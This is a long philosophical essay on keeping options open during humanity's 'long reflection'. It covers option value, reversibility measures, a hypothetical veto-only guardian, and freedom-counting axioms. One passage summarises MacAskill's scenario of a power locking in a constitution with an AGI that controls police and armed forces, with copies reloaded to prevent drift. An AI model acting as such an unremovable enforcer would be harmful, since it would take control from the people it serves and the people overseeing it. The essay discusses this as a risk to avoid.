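# Keeping options open during a long moral reflection: how to weigh lost options before values are settled

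## The long reflection and the advice to keep options open

The long reflection is a proposed long, safe period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Its best-known advocates are the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The proposal comes with practical advice to keep options open until the reflection is over. Most people follow some version of that advice in their own lives, but it is much harder for a civilisation to follow, because nearly everything a civilisation does rules out some possible future, and someone has to judge which of those losses matter.

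### What the reflection is for

Ord makes the reflection the second of three phases. In the first, humanity reaches what he calls existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. (An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape.) In the third, humanity fulfils its potential.

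Security has to come first, and *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, reproduces the arithmetic behind this. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. A reflection of ten thousand years would take just as long, and the chance of surviving it would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is slightly above 90%. So a long reflection needs a risk that keeps falling or is already tiny.

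Ord wants the reflection to reach a final answer about which future would be best. He adds two fallbacks, in passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, sets out at length. If moral questions have true answers, the reflection should find the true one. If they do not, it should find the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If convergence is impossible too, the aim becomes the best available conciliation between the remaining views, which might mean dividing the galaxies among them. Such a division would require keeping options open, since the futures the parties want must all still be possible.

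MacAskill's description is close to Ord's. In the extracts that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* gives from his book, the long reflection is a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth doing this for many centuries before anyone takes irreversible actions such as locking in values or spreading across the stars. He also thinks that wanting to keep options open is a reason to prevent smaller lock-ins along the way.

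The advice to keep options open draws on a comparison of history to molten glass. People can blow hot glass into many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set, and its shape, good or bad, will then be very hard to change. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical reading of the book, calls three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. If the third claim is false and values keep changing indefinitely, then waiting does little harm but also protects little.

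The EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* lists widely varying proposals for the length of the reflection. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, went as far as perhaps a million. The reasoning behind these figures is that if civilisation could last for hundreds of millions of years, even a very long delay would take up a small part of its history. Nobody derives the figures from a model of how fast moral inquiry moves.

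The same entry reports an objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. They argue that reducing existential risk to almost nothing will very likely require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to settle. If they are right, humanity cannot make itself safe before the reflection begins without giving up some options.

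The other concerns whether reflection improves anything. In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if moral change is a random walk and present values are a lucky result, another thousand years of change might only move values back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral change is not generally random, because what the best arguments support is one of the forces acting on it, though he conceded that this force is weak. He sees the reflection as an attempt to give it time to work before anyone does something drastic.

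### The basic terms, in one everyday case

Ana is sixteen, and her school timetable has room for chemistry or music, but not both. Each life she could still lead is an *option*: doctor, pharmacist, cellist, music teacher. Her *option set* is all the options open to her at a given time. If she drops chemistry, doctor and pharmacist leave the set, though perhaps not permanently, since she might take chemistry again at evening classes when she is twenty-five. For a civilisation, an option is a future it can still reach.

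The *weight* of an option is the number that measures how much its loss counts. A medical career may have almost no weight for Ana if she faints at the sight of blood, but it may outweigh everything else on the list if she has wanted to be a doctor since she was six.

Ana is also unsure what makes a life good. One view is that helping people does, and another is that making beautiful things does. A *moral theory* is a view of this kind about how good each future open to humanity would be. Ana's *credence* in a view is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she finds the two views equally plausible and takes no third one seriously, her credence in each is 0.5.

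*Lock-in* is a state in which nobody can change some values or institutions any more. Nothing in ordinary adolescence matches this exactly, because people can usually still change course if they accept some loss. The closest analogy would be a family trust that pays only for medical school, under terms that no trustee or court can change. Even if Ana and everyone else came to want the money used differently, the trust would still pay only for medical school.

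Lock-in is hard to define precisely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill points out that some of the most worrying cases involve rulers who *could* change their society but never will. He prefers a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards. "Notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, so lock-in is too, which makes it hard to forbid with a clear rule.

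### Bostrom's argument from option value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given the advice its best-known justification some years before either book. Most of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) concerns how much is at stake in risks to humanity's entire future. Under the heading "Keeping our options alive", however, he suggests that people's present understanding of value may well be confused. They may not know in any detail what would count as a great success for humanity, and the best outcomes may be ones nobody can yet imagine. If so, there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act accordingly, and even more in improving that ability.

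*Option value* is the value of being able to choose later, with better knowledge, instead of now. In Ana's case, suppose her life will score 100 if it fits the correct view of a good life and 0 if it does not. She has a credence of 0.5 in each view, so committing to medicine or music today has an expected value of 50. Now suppose she can keep both subjects going for two more years by paying for evening classes, at a cost of 10, and will then know which view is correct. Waiting is then worth 100 − 10 = 90. Before subtracting the cost of the classes, being able to choose later adds 50.

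That figure depends heavily on how much she learns. If two years of thought would lead her to the correct view only seven times in ten, waiting is worth 70 − 10 = 60, which is still more than choosing now. At six times in ten, waiting is worth 50, the same as choosing now. Keeping options open has no option value for someone who will choose no better later than now.

Bostrom's conditions for a good position from which to choose reflect this. Humanity should want to reach a state in which:

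- (a) it has far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than it has today;
- (b) it is far better at solving problems of global coordination;
- (c) it has far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
- (d) its values and preferences have not become corrupted on the way there, and have if possible improved.

Conditions (b) and (c) enlarge the option set, since a civilisation that can cooperate and build can reach futures that a weaker one cannot. Condition (a) helps the civilisation foresee what each option would bring and understand what that would mean. Condition (d) makes it more likely to want the good options. Bostrom therefore reinterprets sustainability as staying on a trajectory with good prospects, even if no single stage along it could last. The advice is not to stand still, since a humanity that froze its technology today might preserve a great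 deal and still fail on (a), (b) and (c).

Critics have attacked the simpler argument that people now need only ensure survival, because their descendants can decide everything else more wisely. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that the descendants may not be wise. If indifferent or malicious agents come to control the future, they will make a worse decision about whether to settle space than people could today. In Ana's example, the later chooser would then be right less than half the time, and delay would do harm. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's fuller version, because condition (d) requires uncorrupted values as well as survival. But applying (d) seems to require some standard of value for telling corruption from improvement, and that standard is what people were unsure of.

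### Viatopia

MacAskill has since presented the long reflection as one proposal for what a "viatopia" would be, and he allows that there may be others. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) uses the term for a halfway stage that puts society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The name means roughly "by way of this place".

MacAskill places the idea between two rivals. Utopians pick an ideal end-state and aim for it, but each generation's perfect society has tended to look dreadful to later ones. "Protopians" (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) reject any such goal and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has some sympathy with them but thinks their method gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during a transition to AI far more capable than people. He thinks someone who doesn't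 know the destination can still tell good waystations from bad ones. His example is a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

Alongside certain goods that would be useful to a society whatever it was aiming at, he lists conditions that would help it to steer. The first is "preserving optionality", so that a wide variety of futures remains possible. The others are:

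- people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values;
- public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time;
- decision-making that helps people to realise what they value;
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional, but it makes keeping options open one condition among several, and it can conflict with the others. Stable arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, for example, are a mild form of lock-in. Anyone balancing stability against optionality needs some idea of how much optionality a given act destroys and how much that matters, and the phrase "a wide variety of futures" does not provide one.

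### A guardian with one power

A single state or company could end a centuries-long reflection for all the others by settling other star systems on its own terms, or by building its values into machines that outlast everyone else. Ord calls in general terms for lasting safeguards and for major changes to norms and institutions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that includes the long reflection among its topics, asks more narrowly what minimum intervention in other countries would keep the world stable, and gives AI-assisted surveillance as an example.

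One possible answer is a *guardian*, a body whose only power would be to block acts that would spoil the reflection. It could forbid a launch, but not order one or decide where the ships should go.

Anyone who wants a guardian has good reason to give it only a veto. A guardian that could also steer humanity would have to rely on some view of what is good, so humanity would be acting on an answer while still looking for one. That view might also become permanent. MacAskill's 2025 essay describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The power would give an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution, along with control of the police and armed forces. It would then store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions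 had not drifted. A guardian built like that could be very hard to remove, and any positive aim in its mandate could be locked in, a risk that limiting it to a veto avoids by keeping such aims out.

The guardian's mistakes would also be easier to correct. If it wrongly blocks a settlement, a later generation can usually permit one, but if it wrongly permits a settlement, the ships may be impossible to recall. Some chances do lapse while people wait, however, and MacAskill's own pessimism about bodies meant to act for future people, which others can co-opt, also applies to a body with a single power.

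Even a bare veto needs limits. The death of a language, the extinction of a beetle, the demolition of a theatre and the first permanent town on Mars are all irreversible, and a guardian that blocked every act that closed an option would bring ordinary life to a halt. It therefore has to decide which losses are grave enough to prevent before anyone has settled what is valuable.

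## Why lost options need weights, and how the circle arises

The guardian's difficulty comes out of an argument with five premises:

1. Every act closes some options, and so does every failure to act.
2. A ban on closing options would therefore forbid everything.
3. So the guardian has to rank losses, and block only the acts that cause grave ones.
4. Ranking losses by how much they matter requires a view about what is valuable.
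5. The long reflection exists to settle what is valuable.

If all five hold, the guardian needs an answer at the start of the reflection that will be available only at the end. The first three are hard to reject. The fourth and fifth are only partly true, and most attempts to escape the circle start with them.

### Every choice closes something

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports the first premise with two everyday cases in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the chance to use that oil during those years is lost for good. The oil case matters more here because a veto causes delay. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, made the same point in 2019, writing that almost everything a person or machine does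 is irreversible and rules out a great many possibilities.

A sceptic could reply that this is true only because the options are described too finely. Sunstein accepts that whether an act is irreversible depends on how it is described. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else, but they can still take a holiday in Norway next year. Similarly, suppose humanity later settles the galaxy in two futures that differ only in whether Jones played tennis or worked. These are two options if every difference counts, but one if small differences are ignored. Deciding whether two descriptions name the same option is called *individuation*. If the guardian individuates coarsely enough, Jones's tennis closes no options, and the first premise is false for most of daily life.

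This reply is good as far as it goes, and any workable guardian would have to adopt it. But someone must choose how coarsely to individuate options. Treating the tennis future and the working future as one option means judging that the difference between them does not matter. Nobody will dispute that judgement, but people would dispute whether a future with wild tigers and a future with tigers only in zoos are the same option. So coarse individuation can spare the guardian trivial cases, but it requires a value judgement before any ranking has begun.

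The second premise follows from the first, and American courts have encountered it. A preliminary injunction is a kind of veto, a court order that stops a project until the judges have heard the case. For years some federal appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that they should normally issue an injunction to prevent it. As Sunstein recounts, they had to make an exception for cases in which the injunction would itself do irreparable damage. For example, if closing a logging road would keep crews from removing diseased trees, the infection could spread through the national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

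Sunstein finds the same pattern in climate policy. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase dependence on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own, and money spent on cleaner equipment cannot be recovered. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, notes that putting off a good action often shrinks its benefits each year and sometimes misses the only chance for it to work. A guardian that forbade all irreversible losses would therefore have to forbid its own vetoes, since they can cause such losses too.

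At the other extreme, a guardian that blocks nothing has to rely on restraint. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, argues briefly against relying on it. Suppose a group repeatedly has the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability that it takes the step each time never falls below some minimum above zero. If the group lasts long enough, it will almost certainly take the step. The essay is about social movements, but the reasoning applies equally to a long reflection and to a steady existential risk.

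This is why the third premise calls for a ranking of losses, though the ranking can be crude. The guardian only has to separate the losses it will allow from those it will not. If it allows both the death of a language and the extinction of a beetle, it does not have to decide which is worse. It could avoid ranking by drawing lots, but then it would be as likely to save a theatre from demolition as to stop an irrevocable launch. If it instead followed a fixed list of forbidden acts, it would be relying on a ranking made by whoever wrote the list.

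### Reversibility as a cost of return

Perhaps the guardian could rank losses by how hard they are to undo, and so avoid asking how bad they are. Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible may be the ends of a continuum, since people can restore even a lost forest at a price. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* turns this into a definition. Suppose a decision takes the world from state A to state B. Its reversibility is the inverse of the direct cost of getting back:

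reversibility of leaving A for B = 1 ÷ (direct cost of returning from B to A)

Dyeing a white cloth black is easy, but making it white again takes far more work, so dyeing it has low reversibility. The direct cost covers only the work of changing back. For a national park that has been built over, it includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing back the animals, but not the lost tax revenue from the businesses there. Where return is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. MichaelA adds that some effects fade without any effort. Politicians who have taken up an issue may drift away from it, for example, so a full measure would also have to include how far the world goes back by itself.

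Armstrong's 2019 thought experiment challenges the idea that an engineer could apply this measure without any opinion about the good life. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The quickest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. How much effort would it take to put things back?

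If this is just a bucket of water, the robot can easily refill it from the pool. If a technician has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them will be slow and expensive. If it is the water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, no one can restore it, because she wants that very water. The physical event is the same in each case, but how hard it is to return to state A depends on which features of A have to come back, and that depends on what people care about.

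When the bucket's contents do not matter and there is something to gain by kicking it, the robot has to kick it instead of playing safe and walking round it. Almost any act does terrible and permanent damage according to some set of preferences one could invent, so a robot that avoided every such act would never move.

One reasonable reply to the industrial case is to measure physical effects. If the wrong salt balance would make a reactor explode, kicking the bucket has large, predictable effects that a machine could detect without consulting anyone's values. Measuring those effects would catch many of the accidents people most want to prevent, but it would miss the widow's loss, which might leave hardly any physical trace. It would also treat big physical changes as serious, which is sometimes wrong. The next section covers more careful measures of this kind that researchers have built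 for machines.

Cost of return has a further weakness even when everyone agrees on what has to come back, because it measures permanence, and permanent losses can be trivial. Sunstein's examples include a wisdom tooth and a very small forest with no wildlife, and he adds that a destroyed refrigerator is as irrecoverable as a dead animal. Every loss that nobody can undo has a reversibility of zero, so the measure cannot distinguish the refrigerator from the end of wild nature, yet these permanent losses are the ones a guardian most needs to tell apart. The 2017 essay calls reversibility one of several determinants of option value and considers it alongside a strategy's "core expected value", meaning how good the strategy would be if one never left it, which is again a judgement of worth.

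### Two reasons to mind a permanent loss

Sunstein concludes that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two ideas in mind. The first is option value, which he takes from environmental economics. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some losses differ in kind from anything that could be offered in exchange. Someone who mourns the extinction of the tiger does not think of it as losing a sum of money, and an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river if people valued the river's history.

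A guardian can't use this idea of distinctness alone to decide what to protect. As Sunstein acknowledges, a thing can have no substitute and still have limited value. People will give up something to save a species, but not everything, and they trade unlike goods against each other all the time. Protecting one irreplaceable thing may also require sacrificing another. Sunstein says he is offering a way of thinking about the loss, not an argument for any particular policy. Everything is unique in some respect, including snowflakes, which nobody proposes to protect, so a guardian already needs values to decide which unique things matter.

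Option value looks more promising, since economists have an exact formula for it.

### What the option-value formula needs

The formula goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to the economist Claude Henry, who reached a similar result the same year. As Sunstein describes it, Arrow and Fisher's example is a virgin redwood forest that its owners could keep for recreation or open to clear-cutting. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents the model in Hanemann's clearer notation.

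There are two periods, now and later. In each, the land is either wild (0) or developed (1), and developed land can never become wild again. The planner knows B₁, the benefit in the first period. B₂, the benefit in the second period, depends on the state of the land and on an unknown fact, θ. E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

If the planner develops now, there is nothing left to decide:

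value of developing = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If the planner preserves the land but expects to learn nothing, the later choice will rest on averages, just as it would today:

value of preserving, without learning = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If the planner preserves the land and will find out θ before choosing again, the later choice can fit the facts:

value of preserving, with learning = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

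Option value is the last of these minus the one before it. It is never negative, because someone who picks the better alternative in each case does at least as well on average as someone who must pick one alternative for all cases.

A numerical example from Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how much difference this can make. A project costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Going ahead today is worth (½ × 4) − 1 = 1, so a simple calculation recommends it. Now suppose the planner can wait one period, and that a benefit in the next period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today. Waiting and then going ahead blindly is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting, finding out, and going ahead only in the good case is worth 0.9 × ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.35. The option value is the difference, 0.45, and it is enough to make waiting better than acting, even though the project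 was a good bet from the beginning. (If next period's benefits counted for less than two-thirds of today's, it would be better not to wait.)

As in Ana's case, the extra value comes from learning. The OECD and many economists call this value "quasi-option value". *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy 1984) also connects flexibility with learning, in a more general setting. The formula is simplest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the conclusions need changing when land can be partly developed. That caveat is relevant to space, which can also be partly settled.

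The whole result depends on B₁ and B₂, but none of this tells the planner what they are. For example, Fisher and Hanemann consider a wild relative of maize from a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, which grows back every year and is immune to several major virus diseases. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value came to $0.328 billion, so developing now would be right only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

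The benefit of preservation in this calculation is the gain to farmers and consumers if breeders use the plant to make maize cheaper. That is a sensible way to value a crop. Someone who thinks a wild species is worth keeping for its own sake would put a different B₂ into the formula and get a different answer. Someone who cared about neither maize nor wild plants would set both benefits of preservation at zero and might find no option value. So the formula can't rank losses until someone has supplied the values.

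We can avoid part of this problem because the unknown fact θ need not be about plants. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) calculates option value when people's future preferences are uncertain, and finds that it can give a powerful reason for conservation. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) take up the same problem in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, using the Amazon as an example of a unique asset whose destruction would burden later generations. In a long reflection, θ could be the moral theory that the reflection ends up supporting. The planner would not have to know which theory is right, only the candidate theories, the score each gives to each future, and a credence in each.

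This weakens the fourth premise considerably, because a ranking would no longer need *settled* values. But it would still need numbers that people disagree about, above all the credences. A later section discusses whether one can average over moral theories at all.

The model also assumes that what the planner learns does not depend on whether anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann flag this assumption as very important, and their *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls it "independent learning". It is plausible for the maize, since the answer comes from research on the plant and not from building on its habitat. It is much less plausible for a civilisation studying its own values, because what it has kept or destroyed will affect what it comes to think.

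### How much is really unsettled

The fifth premise is too strong if it means that nobody may rely on any value until the reflection is over. Ord and MacAskill both want humanity to be safe from catastrophe before the reflection starts, which assumes that a catastrophe would be bad. Armstrong similarly thinks a measure of low impact has to include some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree that certain changes are minor. For example, a Buddhist monk and a hedge-fund manager would presumably both let the robot kick an ordinary bucket.

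So the argument should be limited to cases where the guardian's ranking depends on values that are still in dispute. If agreed values were enough to separate grave losses from tolerable ones, the circle would not be a serious problem. Whether they are enough depends on which proposals the guardian has to judge, and they seem unlikely to always be enough for proposals that would shape the whole future of a civilisation.

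### Three kinds of circle

People who call the guardian's task circular may have any of three different problems in mind, and solving one may not solve the others.

A "grave loss" is presumably the loss of something very valuable. On Ord's fallback for a world without moral truths, what is valuable is whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. But a process is ideal only if, among other things, no grave loss has spoiled it, so the definition is circular. Someone who believes in moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone concludes can avoid this, because they don't define "valuable" in terms of the reflection.

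A guardian told to block existential catastrophes would still need a theory of value to recognise some of them. It could recognise extinction without one, but not a ruined future that is still populated. Bostrom's definition refers to the potential for *desirable* future development, and he grants that this makes the concept partly normative. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the term by loss of expected value or by loss of potential. The first definition refers to value explicitly, and the second still requires us to ask what the potential is for.

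Even if the guardian knows exactly what "grave" means, it still has to justify the weights it uses, and that justification is circular. If someone asks why it gives a high weight to wild nature, it must appeal to some view of what is good. At the start, no view has come through the reflection yet, so the guardian can only appeal to one that seems plausible to people now, and the reflection was meant to examine that plausibility.

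This does not make all weights arbitrary. Ana has to decide about chemistry before she knows what makes a life good, and she can reasonably act on her best guess. But a guardian would be imposing its guess on everyone for centuries, while Ana is choosing only for herself. The guardian might also wrongly allow losses that can't be repaired.

The weights help determine which options survive, and the surviving options help form the people who do the reflecting. If the guardian gives wild nature a low weight and lets it disappear, later generations will grow up without it. They may not miss it, and may conclude that the weight was right. Some economists who cite Beltratti and colleagues treat future preferences as partly a product of what earlier people preserved, which a later section discusses in detail. Because this causal circle is a process in the world and not a fault in anyone's reasoning,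 neither clear definitions nor excellent reasons for the weights would stop it.

A guardian could define the weight of a loss as the number of futures it closes. That definition is not circular, but the guardian would still owe people a reason for thinking that this number is what matters, and its choice would still affect what later generations come to value.

### The six-futures example

A small worked case will make it possible to compare different ways of setting the weights. Suppose that humanity can still reach exactly six futures:

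- **a1, a2, a3 and a4**: humanity settles other star systems. The four are nearly identical and differ only in which star the first ships head for.
- **b**: civilisation stays on Earth and lives alongside wild nature.
- **c**: civilisation consists of digital minds, which run on computers instead of brains.

Three proposals come before the guardian, each of them irreversible:

- **X** is an energy scheme that would destroy the last large wild areas. It closes b.
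- **Y** is a treaty that commits all ships to a single first destination. It closes a2, a3 and a4, and leaves a1.
- **Z** is a ban on digital minds that nobody could ever repeal. It closes c.

People take three moral theories seriously. T1 favours spreading human life widely, T2 puts living nature first, and T3 places the most value on the kinds of experience that only digital minds could have. Each theory scores every future from 0 to 10, and people's credences in the three theories add up to 1.

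| Future | T1 (credence 0.55) | T2 (credence 0.30) | T3 (credence 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4 (each) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| b | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| c | 6 | 0 | 10 |

We do not assume that a 10 on one theory means the same as a 10 on another. For now, we also leave out credences and count a proposal as harmful if it makes the best future unreachable.

Someone who holds T1 will find that none of X, Y and Z lowers the best score still available. X and Z close futures she ranks below settling space, and Y closes three of her four favourites but leaves one that is just as good. Someone who holds T2 will think X is a disaster, because it lowers the best available score from 10 to 5. He won't object to Z, and may even welcome it, because it closes the only future he scores at 0. Someone who holds T3 will think Z is the disaster, because it lowers the best available score from 10 to 3, while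 X only closes the future she likes least.

The three would therefore want the guardian to veto nothing, X and Z respectively. A guardian that tried to keep every option open would block all three proposals, including Y, which closes half of the futures on the list but which none of them objects to.

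## Counting options without judging them

The most direct way out of the circle is to rank losses by counting them, which requires no theory of value. The guardian would list the futures humanity can still reach, count how many each proposal closes, and treat the largest number as the gravest loss. In the six-futures example, X (the energy scheme) and Z (the ban on digital minds) each close one future, while Y (the treaty on a single first destination) closes three. The guardian would therefore block Y first, although nobody who holds T1, T2 or T3 objects to it.

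Counting is the simplest *value-neutral measure* of a set of options, meaning one that uses no judgement about how good the options are. It gives a poor result for Y, but there are serious mathematical and philosophical arguments for it.

### The axioms that leave only counting

The mathematics comes from economists who wanted to know when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms, or conditions that a sensible ranking should meet. Below, A ≽ B means set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means it offers more, and A ~ B means they offer the same amount.

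- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever that option is.
- **Strict monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change which of them offers more.

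Pattanaik and Xu assumed that the ranking is also transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). They proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that ranks sets by how many members they have.

The six futures illustrate the proof. X leaves {a1, a2, a3, a4, c} and Z leaves {a1, a2, a3, a4, b}. By the no-choice axiom, {c} ~ {b}. By independence, the two sides stay equal as we add a1, a2, a3 and a4 to both, one at a time, so X and Z leave humanity equally free.

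Y leaves only {a1, b, c}. Since {b} ~ {a2}, adding a1 and c to both sides gives {a1, b, c} ~ {a1, a2, c}. By monotonicity {a2, a3} ≻ {a2}, and adding a1 and c again gives {a1, a2, a3, c} ≻ {a1, a2, c}. Another step of the same kind adds a4, so X leaves a better set than Y, and Y is the worst of the three proposals. The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the general proof, which builds up sets of any finite size in the same way.

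If we give each option a positive weight and rank sets by their total weight, the no-choice axiom is what forces the weights to be equal. Without it, we could choose any positive weights and still satisfy the other two axioms. Monotonicity would hold because a second option always adds something, and independence would hold because adding the same option to two sets adds the same amount to both. The no-choice axiom treats being left with only b as the same as being left with only c. Accepting it therefore means assuming that b and c have the same weight, when the guardian wanted to find out whether they do.

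Pattanaik and Xu called counting "naive" and did not recommend it. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they thought of their result as "a sort of impossibility theorem". If plausible axioms lead to a rule that nobody should accept, at least one of the axioms must be rejected, and they suspected independence. A train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, so if we add a red car to each, independence implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} also offer equal freedom. But a choice between two cars that differ only in colour seems to offer less freedom than a choice between a train and a car. This objection concerns similarity between options, which the next section discusses.

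### Non-specific value

The philosophical case for a neutral measure comes mainly from Ian Carter (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work on measuring freedom. On his account, the freedom to practise a religion, for example, has *specific* value, which depends on what religious practice is good for. Carter thinks freedom also has *non-specific* value, meaning value simply as freedom, whatever the options are good for. If so, it matters how much freedom a person has overall, and a measure of it must ignore the worth of the things she is free to do.

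Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, collects the usual liberal reasons for caring about options apart from what they are good for. Several of these reasons go back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A government may be wrong about which ways of living are worthwhile, so it should leave open some that it thinks worthless. Even where it is right, its belief does not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice as well as in argument. Everyone may also gain from what people discover by living in ways nobody had approved beforehand, a theme that Friedrich Hayek developed in *The Constitution of Liberty*.

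These reasons apply especially well to a long reflection because the guardian admits from the start that nobody has settled what a good life is, whereas Mill's government may be mistaken about it.

The insurance argument supports a pure count only under strong conditions, though. Suppose exactly one of the six futures has any value, and each is equally likely to be that one. Then Y has a one-in-two chance of destroying all the value at stake, X and Z each have a one-in-six chance, and the count gives the right ranking. But a1 to a4 differ only in which star the first ships head for. If a3 turned out to be the best future, a1 would almost certainly be nearly as good, so Y would destroy very little value. Counting works as insurance when people know nothing about the options and can't infer one option's value from another's, and neither condition holds here. Garnett quotes the philosopher Matthew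 Kramer making a related point about ordinary politics, that people do misjudge which freedoms matter but also very often judge correctly.

Carter says that freedom has value both as such and because of what it leads to, so he does not claim that only the number of options matters. Garnett settles on three dimensions, which are how valuable the particular options are, how varied they are, and how many there are. He thinks a state that wants to be neutral has reason to include the plain count. How much weight the count should get depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which he says only substantive philosophical debate can settle. A guardian could reasonably accept all of this and include a count in its ranking, but it would need the outcome of that debate to know how much weight to give it.

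### Trivial and dreadful options

The best-known objection to counting is Charles Taylor's 1979 comparison of Britain with communist Albania. Albania had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights, so a Londoner might well run into more restrictions in a day than an Albanian. Nobody would conclude that Albania was freer, because freedom of worship matters more than driving through a junction without stopping. A defender of counting can reply that a ban on religion rules out an enormous number of separate acts, while a red light only delays one. This reply may work for Albania, but it makes the result depend on how finely we divide up acts of worship.

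Amartya Sen objected to the axioms themselves. As Barberà and colleagues recount, he imagined wanting to walk home from the office and compared being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk normally. Each situation gives him a single option, so the no-choice axiom ranks them as equal, which Sen found absurd. One can also use the example against monotonicity, since permission to hop hardly makes him freer if he can already walk home. Someone who holds T2 scores c, the digital civilisation, at 0, so she might likewise see no loss of freedom worth mentioning in Z.

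Carter replies that measures of this kind measure something other than freedom. If a person's freedom goes up whenever her options get better, the measure is tracking the value of the options, and we could talk about that value directly. Garnett gives an everyday example. If your apples are better than mine, it doesn't follow that you have more apples.

This seems right as a claim about what "more freedom" means, but it helps the guardian much less. The guardian has to find out which losses are grave, and on that question Taylor and Sen have the better argument, because someone who loses her only good apple has lost something serious however many bad ones remain.

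A compromise would be to keep the count but leave out options that no sensible person would want. The political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden had explored this in 1982, before Pattanaik and Xu wrote. They called an option *significant* in a set if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else there. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Both principles sound harmless, but together they contradict the no-choice axiom as soon as there are two options that every reasonable person ranks the same way. Sen's journey home is enough to show it:

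- {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant.
- {hop} ~ {walk}, by the no-choice axiom.
- {walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant.

The full chain implies that {walk, hop} is better than itself, which is a contradiction. So anyone who wants to ignore trivial options on these terms must stop treating all single options as equal and then decide which are better.

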